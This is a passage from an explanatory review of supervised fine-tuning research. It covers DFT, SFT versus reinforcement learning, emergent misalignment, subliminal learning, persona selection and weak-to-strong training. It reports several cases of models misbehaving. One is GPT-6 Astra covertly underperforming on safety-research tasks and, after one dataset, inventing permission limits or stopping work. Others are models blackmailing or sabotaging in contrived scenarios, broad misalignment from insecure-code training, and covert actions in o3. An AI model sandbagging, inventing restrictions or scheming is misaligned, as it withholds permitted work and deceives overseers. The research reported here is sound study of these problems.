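The derivation is correct, but it makes the problem look worse than it is. The weight of 1/π applies to a response that the model would sample with probability π, so the two cancel on average, and the size of SFT's gradient on the demonstrated token's logit never exceeds 1. SFT still differs from DFT in that its gradient is largest for unlikely tokens, while DFT's is largest for tokens with a probability near one half.

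DFT improved results when Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.3 to 23.6 with SFT and to 37.2 with DFT. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.0 to 6.3 with SFT and to 11.0 with DFT. The training and the tests both covered mathematics, so these results don't show that DFT helps a skill transfer to other subjects. The researchers also sampled answers from the models' unmodified probabilities. DFT favours tokens that are already likely, so part of its advantage may come from sampling fewer unlikely tokens.

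DFT also has a clear drawback. Yu and colleagues point out that a low probability can indicate either a noisy token or a hard step worth learning, and that methods based on the model's confidence suppress new facts. If a model gives "70" a probability of 0.02 in the Everest answer, DFT pushes that probability up about one-fiftieth as strongly as SFT does.

### Training length, data and model strength

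Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some reported failures of SFT come from stopping training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified chains of thought from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but only a little at programming and science, and it had become worse at following instructions. When they trained for eight epochs, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and finally passed the base model's.

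Response length rose sharply early in training, when models repeatedly explored unproductive paths, and fell as scores recovered. A researcher who tested only the early checkpoints would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. Overfitting became severe only after 16 epochs at a high, constant learning rate.

The data mattered as much as the length of training. These are Qwen3-14B-Base's scores after eight epochs on different datasets:

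| Training data | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long chains of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same without the chains of thought | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, a set of lower quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzles with long chains of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

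The last row is striking because a toy arithmetic game is unrelated to programming or science. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking and backtracking carried over. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning, but they gained little or got worse.

The NuminaMath row is also relevant to DFT, because Wu and colleagues took their training solutions from NuminaMath. DFT may have done well there partly because it gives less weight to unlikely tokens in poor solutions, so its advantage could be smaller on better data.

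Ren and colleagues compared SFT with the base model, so their results show that SFT can generalise but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning. The recovery doesn't always happen, either. Yu and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues in which out-of-distribution scores rose and then fell, possibly because the tasks were different. Even in the successful runs, the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Safety declined much more with chains of thought than without them, and some models reasoned that a harmful request was educational before answering it.

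### Giving SFT as many responses as reinforcement learning

Most comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use the same prompts for both, but reinforcement learning generates several responses to each prompt. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, using eight responses per problem in reinforcement learning. They then tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

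The first SFT runs used one correct response per problem. Responses from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, gave an average of 34.9. Responses from the RL-trained model gave 38.7, and a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B gave 40.1. The stronger model was again the worse teacher, as expected if distance from the starting model matters.

They then increased the number of responses in stages:

- **Solvable problems only.** They kept one response for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved during reinforcement learning. This gave better general reasoning than using all the problems.
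- **As many correct responses.** About 39,600 responses brought SFT close to reinforcement learning.
- **As many responses in total.** Adding about 98,600 responses with wrong final answers brought the dataset to about 138,000, and SFT scored 43.7.

According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage to its focus on problems of medium difficulty, which the model solves only some of the time. The benefit of leaving out unsolved problems fits this explanation. A developer can also filter SFT data to focus on problems of medium difficulty.

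Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers helped because they still contain many correct steps. Including them also more than tripled the size of the dataset. Size itself seems to matter, since training for several epochs on fewer responses, with about the same computation, gave worse results. Ren and colleagues found the reverse, with eight passes over about 2,560 examples beating one pass over eight times as many. Their examples came from a much stronger reasoning model and were probably harder to fit, so repetition may have helped more than variety.

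Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger datasets to rare solution methods. They had a model label the methods in each response, and it identified 138 kinds, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. Larger datasets included more of the rare ones. When they trained on responses that used only common methods, correct answers on one benchmark used rare methods 40 times, compared with 108 after training on unfiltered responses. They also prove, for a very simplified one-layer model, that SFT generalises to methods that are frequent enough in its data and fails on those that are too rare. These results support the explanation, though the labels come from a model and may be unreliable.

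Among mixtures of 138,000 responses, the best took 90% from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B. SFT on this mixture scored 44.4, 0.6 points above reinforcement learning. That gap is about one standard error of the difference, and the researchers chose the mixture using the same benchmarks and ran each setting once. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5. The results support the claim that SFT matched reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence that it did better.

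SFT also matched reinforcement learning only when it used responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. SFT scored 36.7 with 138,000 responses from Qwen3-14B alone. So the study refutes the claim that the SFT loss can only produce memorisation, but it doesn't give developers a way to do without reinforcement learning.

### Scores below chance

Some of the individual scores in Hou and colleagues' smaller runs are hard to believe. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2 and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1, and 0.8 on a variant called MMLU-Pro+.

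A model that had forgotten everything but still picked an option would score about 10%. This model scored 1.1%, so it must have failed to give a readable answer to roughly nine questions in ten, or more if it retained some of the relevant knowledge. On each of the other ten benchmarks, it either improved on the base model or fell by at most 4.3 points, which also suggests that its knowledge was intact.

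The most likely cause is the answer format. The training prompts asked for the final answer inside a LaTeX box, and a grading program that looks for a phrase like "the answer is C" would miss it. Training on Qwen3-14B's long responses could also have taught the model to reason past the test's length limit. In either case, the score measures whether the program could find an answer.

These two tests have a large effect on the averages. Leaving them out of the results for one response per problem gives:

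| Training | All twelve benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the reinforcement learning model's responses | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |

With the two tests excluded, SFT on a well-chosen mixture had nearly matched reinforcement learning before Hou and colleagues added more data. The larger datasets may therefore have helped mainly by restoring readable answers. With more data, the average score of SFT on the reinforcement learning model's responses rose by 5 points. Regaining that model's scores on the two tests would account for 3.7 of those points.

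The same doubt applies to some of the gains from reinforcement learning. The base model scored no better than guessing on MMLU-Pro and only 10.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the BIG-Bench Hard score to 42.9, but some of this improvement may reflect clearer answers rather than better reasoning. Regrading the saved responses with a program that accepts several answer formats would show how much, without further training.

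## Traits acquired beyond what the examples show

Training on Qwen3-14B's mathematics solutions seems to have changed how a student model presented its answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions, which nobody had intended. SFT can also change a model's opinions and its willingness to do harm. A model can acquire such a trait in three ways, which leave different traces in the data:

| How the model acquires the trait | Example | What a reader would find in the dataset |
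|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations show it | Noncommittal answers produce a noncommittal model | the trait itself |
| The model generalises from a narrow set | Insecure code produces a model that praises tyrants | only the narrow behaviour |
| A teacher's unrelated text carries it | Lists of numbers produce a model that favours wolves | nothing relevant |

### Opinions in ordinary instruction data

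In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on demonstrations from either WildChat or Alpaca. They then asked the models 550 questions on eleven disputed topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each response as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The models adopted the stance most common in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and training on them raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and the same base model became 15 points more supportive. Both datasets are popular for teaching models to follow instructions, so a developer choosing between them for that purpose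 would also influence the opinions the model expresses.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment.

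Two controls help identify the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly had none when the user asked for it for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the code in the two insecure versions is nearly identical, so the code alone can't explain the result. The difference lies in what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

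The 20% figure shouldn't be read as a general rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which rescoring the same responses with a different judge or threshold changed the rate substantially. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect varies considerably between questions as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers.

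One explanation is that pretraining gives a model representations of villainous characters, and fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthens them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by looking for directions in a model's internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on bad data raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

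Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models by strengthening or weakening single features, such as one for sarcasm or deception. Changing a single feature produced misalignment in up to 62% of a healthy model's responses and nearly eliminated it in misaligned models. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

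Another explanation is that training induces broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, as argued in work by Soligo and colleagues that *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites. A narrowly misaligned model would write flawed code only when someone asks for code, while a broadly misaligned one would harm users in general. Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong case in which a model fitted the bad data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible, since the broad solution may be easy to reach because the villain persona is already in the model.

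### Lists of numbers and subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass between models through data that have nothing to do with it. The procedure is:

1. Tell a teacher model, in its system prompt, that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
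4. Fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system prompt about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student named the teacher's animal much more often. With GPT-4.1 nano, the rate for owls rose from 12% to over 60%. The trait generally didn't transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers don't seem to contain a hidden message that any model could read.

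Cloud and colleagues also proved that imitation pulls a student towards its teacher when both start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose the teacher's parameters have moved from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on some input change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of imitation moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

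Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the expression would no longer be a square. The proof covers only one small step, and it shows the direction of the movement but not its size, which could be negligible.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in open models. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate ranks. It also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in training and testing. Here is how often Qwen2.5-7B students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, against 8.9% before training:

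| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | none | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the researchers applied the adapter only to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, but it vanished when they applied the adapter everywhere else.

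Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive, though. It was strongest with LoRA and with the same system prompt in training and deployment, and many developers use each of these. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

These experiments used data that researchers had designed or filtered for the purpose. In June 2026, Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a commercial model's own SFT data in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. They applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also had reinforcement learning.

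The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, compliance with harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also compared responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly, which the researchers hadn't expected.

The comparison suggests that Gemini's own reinforcement learning left these traits largely unchanged, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning matters little for safety. The responses in the SFT data may come from earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning, in which case SFT would be passing on its effects. Reinforcement learning contributed substantially to DeepSeek-R1's mathematics, for example, yet the final round hardly raised the model's AIME score, because SFT had already passed on what an earlier model had learned that way.

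A better test would use SFT data from people or from models never trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers limit their claim to Gemini and say it may not hold for future versions.

*Value Drifts* gives some independent support. After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on two popular preference datasets with PPO, DPO and SimPO, and concluded that this changed the models' values very little. Some of the changes they measured are larger than that conclusion suggests. On climate change, PPO raised the share of supportive responses by 20 points and SimPO by 27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had added on immigration.

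The researchers attribute the generally small changes in values to the preference data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually took the same side and differed mainly in style. When they built pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO moved a Llama model 53 points towards support on immigration. PPO hardly moved it, probably because of the penalty for departing from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. A later stage can therefore change a model's values if its data contrast different values and its training settings allow the change.

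OpenAI's report of November 4, 2026 describes a trait that did grow during reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content but different names and comments, which presented the work as safety research in one version and as AI capabilities research in the other. Astra completed 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, often without telling the user that it was holding back.

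The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six points. In certain tests, one of the graders in that stage rated covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion. If OpenAI had compared an SFT-only Astra with the final model, as DeepMind did with Gemini, it would probably have seen a clear difference.

SFT may still have contributed. One SFT dataset made the model more likely to invent permission limits or stop work on safety grounds. When OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the finished model, the gap disappeared. Perhaps SFT supplied a tendency that reinforcement learning then strengthened, but OpenAI couldn't establish the cause, and subtracting weights may have side effects. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, suggests that the model treats such tasks as dubious but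 avoids refusing openly. This fits another result, in which the gap shrank to 0.75 points once OpenAI excluded every attempt whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

### Why deleting bad examples may not remove a trait

If a model picks up an unwanted trait from SFT, the obvious remedy is to delete the demonstrations that show it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The model learns the trait from demonstrations that show it.
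2. A person or a classifier can find nearly all of them.
3. The remaining demonstrations don't encourage the trait.

Emergent misalignment gives a reason to doubt that filtering the training data would remove such traits, because a filter that looks for threats against humanity would keep all the insecure code. A follow-up by Google DeepMind's team tested filtering on traits that an SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash had and Olmo 3 did not. These included date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived scenario.

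The researchers drew 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different teachers' responses to them. The student showed both traits when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely lost them when trained on the original Olmo 3 responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Responses from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave a similar pattern.

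The team then picked out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date, and treated them separately:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | yes |
| deleted | Gemini's | yes, almost unchanged |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | no |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts for which at least one of the two responses involved role-play. DeepMind interprets this to mean that Gemini readily plays roles, and that a student that learns to do so will also play the blackmailer. Blackmail was generally easy to transmit. Using Gemini's responses on just 89 safety prompts, where at least one response was a refusal, also increased it.

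The table shows that the date prompts were enough to cause the confusion (fourth row) but weren't necessary (second row). Something in the other 9,266 responses also encourages the trait, so the remedy would fail even if the first two premises were both true. Replacing responses works better than deleting them because it gives the model examples of the opposite behaviour.

### The persona selection model and its rivals

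Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a general account that could explain why the trait survives. It makes two claims:

- In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
- Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

On this view, each demonstration is evidence about what kind of character would give that response to that prompt. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user asked for the flaws, writing them is evidence only of obedience. This is why inoculation prompting, which adds such a request to the training prompts, can prevent the wider misalignment.

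A model can also learn a behavior from descriptions of it. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text describing an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could defeat a filter. Suppose the training data favour either a character who doubts dates or one who accepts them. Each Gemini response to a date prompt is 1.2 times as likely to come from the doubter, and each of its other responses 1.01 times as likely. Adding up the logarithms gives the total evidence for the doubter:

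| Treatment of the date prompts | From the 734 date prompts | From the other 9,266 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Gemini's responses | +134 | +92 | +226 |
| Delete them | 0 | +92 | +92 |
| Replace them with equally strong evidence for the other character | −134 | +92 | −42 |

Only replacement changes the sign. But with totals this large, this simple version makes the choice between characters almost certain, so a model trained on a random mixture of Gemini and Olmo responses should switch abruptly from one character to the other when the mixture is about half and half. In DeepMind's experiment, date confusion instead rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The researchers count this as mild evidence for something like persona selection, because it suggests an underlying quantity that more data increases. The smooth rise is also evidence against the idea that training picks a single character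 outright.

They also considered several other explanations:

| Explanation | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait, whatever the SFT data | unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, because other teachers' responses largely removed them |
| The prompts encourage the trait or leave the behaviour open | unlikely for those two, because both appeared with Olmo's prompts |
| Subliminal learning | unlikely in its simple form, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights |
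| SFT identifies the model as Gemini, and it falls back on what pretraining text says about Gemini | unlikely in its simple form, because Gemini's traits responded differently to the same changes |
| The remaining responses contain mild versions of the trait that a filter misses | open |
| The remaining responses together imply a character with the trait | open |

A third trait is that Gemini expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The prompts may explain this, since these expressions decreased when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

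The calculation above fits both open explanations equally well, because many faint hints of date confusion would add up in the same way as evidence about a character. One test would be to have another model rewrite the remaining Gemini responses, keeping anything related to dates but changing the tone and manner. If the trait persisted, the faint hints would be the more likely cause.

A more general weakness of persona selection is that almost any change in behaviour fits some character. The account is most convincing where it predicts an otherwise surprising result, as with the security-course control, and where researchers can find the character inside the model. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer post-training will make models less like the characters they learned in pretraining.

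### Using demonstrations to shape character

Developers also try to teach good character through SFT, and the simplest approach, demonstrating good behaviour, can work surprisingly badly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned it on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved:

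| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also discuss the ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The researchers got responses that discussed ethics by giving the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, but this dataset was as effective as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. Training on it also gave better results on a broader assessment of alignment, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned to recognise the test. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response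 to fit its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, also teaches reasons. A model receives a safety policy along with a prompt and writes a chain of thought that applies the policy. A judge model removes poor examples. The model is then fine-tuned on the rest with the policy left out of the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that can see the policy.

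In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a study with Apollo Research, this method reduced covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in o3. The result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the demonstrations and how much from reinforcement learning. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

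Li and colleagues developed another approach, model spec midtraining, which trains a pretrained model on synthetic documents that describe how it should behave and why, and then on chat demonstrations. The documents are meant to influence what the model generalises from the demonstrations.

Google DeepMind tried both midtraining on documents and fine-tuning on chat demonstrations with Gemini 3 Flash. The demonstrations contained only single-turn advice, but the traits they taught also affected the model's behavior in long adversarial conversations and tasks with tools. The documents were better at teaching the model to list the traits when asked. However, early versions of the model could name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation, and midtraining often damaged the model's other abilities.

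The team's demonstrations also had unwanted effects. The researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification, to encourage it to check what a user meant, but it began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too many of them. The new data also included no tool use, so the model sometimes became worse at using tools, which in a safety test can look like a refusal to do something harmful. Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped with both the tool-use problem and the loss of other abilities.

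Evidence is mixed on how long the effect of such documents lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that improvements from their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model of about o4-mini's size on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, and a copy of the model on the same number of documents about AIs that behaved badly. After SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the two models scored about the same in realistic tests.

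Two differences between the studies could explain this. Anthropic's documents describe a particular assistant and its reasons, while OpenAI's describe various fictional AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left safety out of the later training. Documents may have a stronger effect when later training reinforces what they describe.

OpenAI has also tried to build character through rewards. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run in which a small share of conversations tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without those conversations. Training on these traits only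 in conversations about health also improved results on tests of deception and cheating, a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment.

Huang, Chen and Dong point out in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that later fine-tuning can weaken the effects of any of these kinds of training, even when the new data are harmless. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that their model resisted this better than another when they fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, nobody has yet compared OpenAI's approach directly with Anthropic's. A fair comparison would apply each approach to the same base model, then put both resulting models through the same harmful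 fine-tuning.

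## Training when no one can supply the correct answer

Most of the training described so far depends on someone who can write a good response, or on a person or program that can recognise one. Some tasks have neither. A laboratory might want a ten-year plan for slowing human ageing, and no expert it could hire would know whether a given plan will work. Judging is often easier than writing, but here nobody can do either reliably. The laboratory would need a model that learns from flawed supervision and ends up better than its supervisors. A simple argument suggests that this is impossible:

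1. SFT makes a model's responses match the demonstrators' in distribution.
2. A model that matches several demonstrators scores the average of their scores.
3. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it.

So an imitator is no better than its best demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transcendence*. Their proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given prompt, and that the model samples from exactly the distribution it learned. In practice, either assumption can fail, and so can premise 1.

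### Averaging out different mistakes

After training, a developer can change how a model picks its answers by adjusting the sampling temperature. To sample at temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 the model follows the distribution it learned, and as the temperature approaches 0 it almost always gives its most probable answer.

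Suppose every demonstrator answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time. A model that has learned their distribution perfectly would then be right this often:

| The demonstrators' wrong answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve different ones, 5% each | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| The same one every time, 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Low temperature works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes that differ from one another and makes a shared mistake worse.

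Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained small models on text records of Lichess games, without giving them the rules or the board positions. They limited each model's training data to games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and blunder in different ways at critical moments.

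The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated one who sometimes blunders, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated one in this way. Stronger players' moves varied less, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, which exclude most of the middle game. They also stress that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

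*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two more ways past the ceiling. One works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% in the other's, so each averages 55%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that copies the mixture is right 83% of the time in both fields. In experiments with simulated experts and fictional facts, a model trained on text from enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts.

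The other way is to combine facts held by different experts. On questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, a model scored 34%, or over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Of the three ways, this is the most relevant to problems that nobody can solve, and it was the hardest to achieve.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In weak-to-strong training, a developer fine-tunes a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker supervisor. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student outperforms the supervisor. A label such as "true" is in effect a one-token demonstration, so the ceiling argument applies here too. But its premise 1 may fail, because the student already knows a lot from pretraining and the labels may only need to indicate which task to do.

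Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI, with a small model standing in for a human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

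PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5. Their results with base models from the GPT-4 family varied a great deal by task:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | a loss term favouring confident predictions, which raised it from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 across the widest gap |
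| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 0.4 across small gaps | passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | first fine-tuning on the responses without the preferences, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The last row matters most for assistants, since a reward model does this task, and it had the worst results.

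Burns and colleagues worried that a strong student would learn to predict what its supervisor would say, mistakes included. A student that fit unlimited data perfectly would do this, and its PGR would be zero. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first epoch. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added 0.15 to the PGR, but finding the peak requires correct labels. The confidence term reduced the copying by letting the student disagree with a label.

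Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but human mistakes may be much easier to copy. Pretraining teaches a model a great deal about what people believe, including what they get wrong, whereas it had given these students little practice at predicting a small model's errors. The pretraining text probably also contained material close to many of the test questions, so the students' knowledge may have been unusually easy to draw out.

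Later work has clarified what makes a good weak supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds which suggest that the supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train too long on its labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that accuracy isn't enough to choose between supervisors, because a student absorbs some errors and filters out others. The best supervisor can therefore depend on the student. Theorists still disagree about why students surpass their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation and early stopping among the existing explanations.

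Others have tried to pick out the trustworthy labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, and it usually gives the most weight to the best one without being given their accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of a supervisor's labels are correct, discards the rest, and then uses each student as the next teacher. That network needs some correct labels for training.

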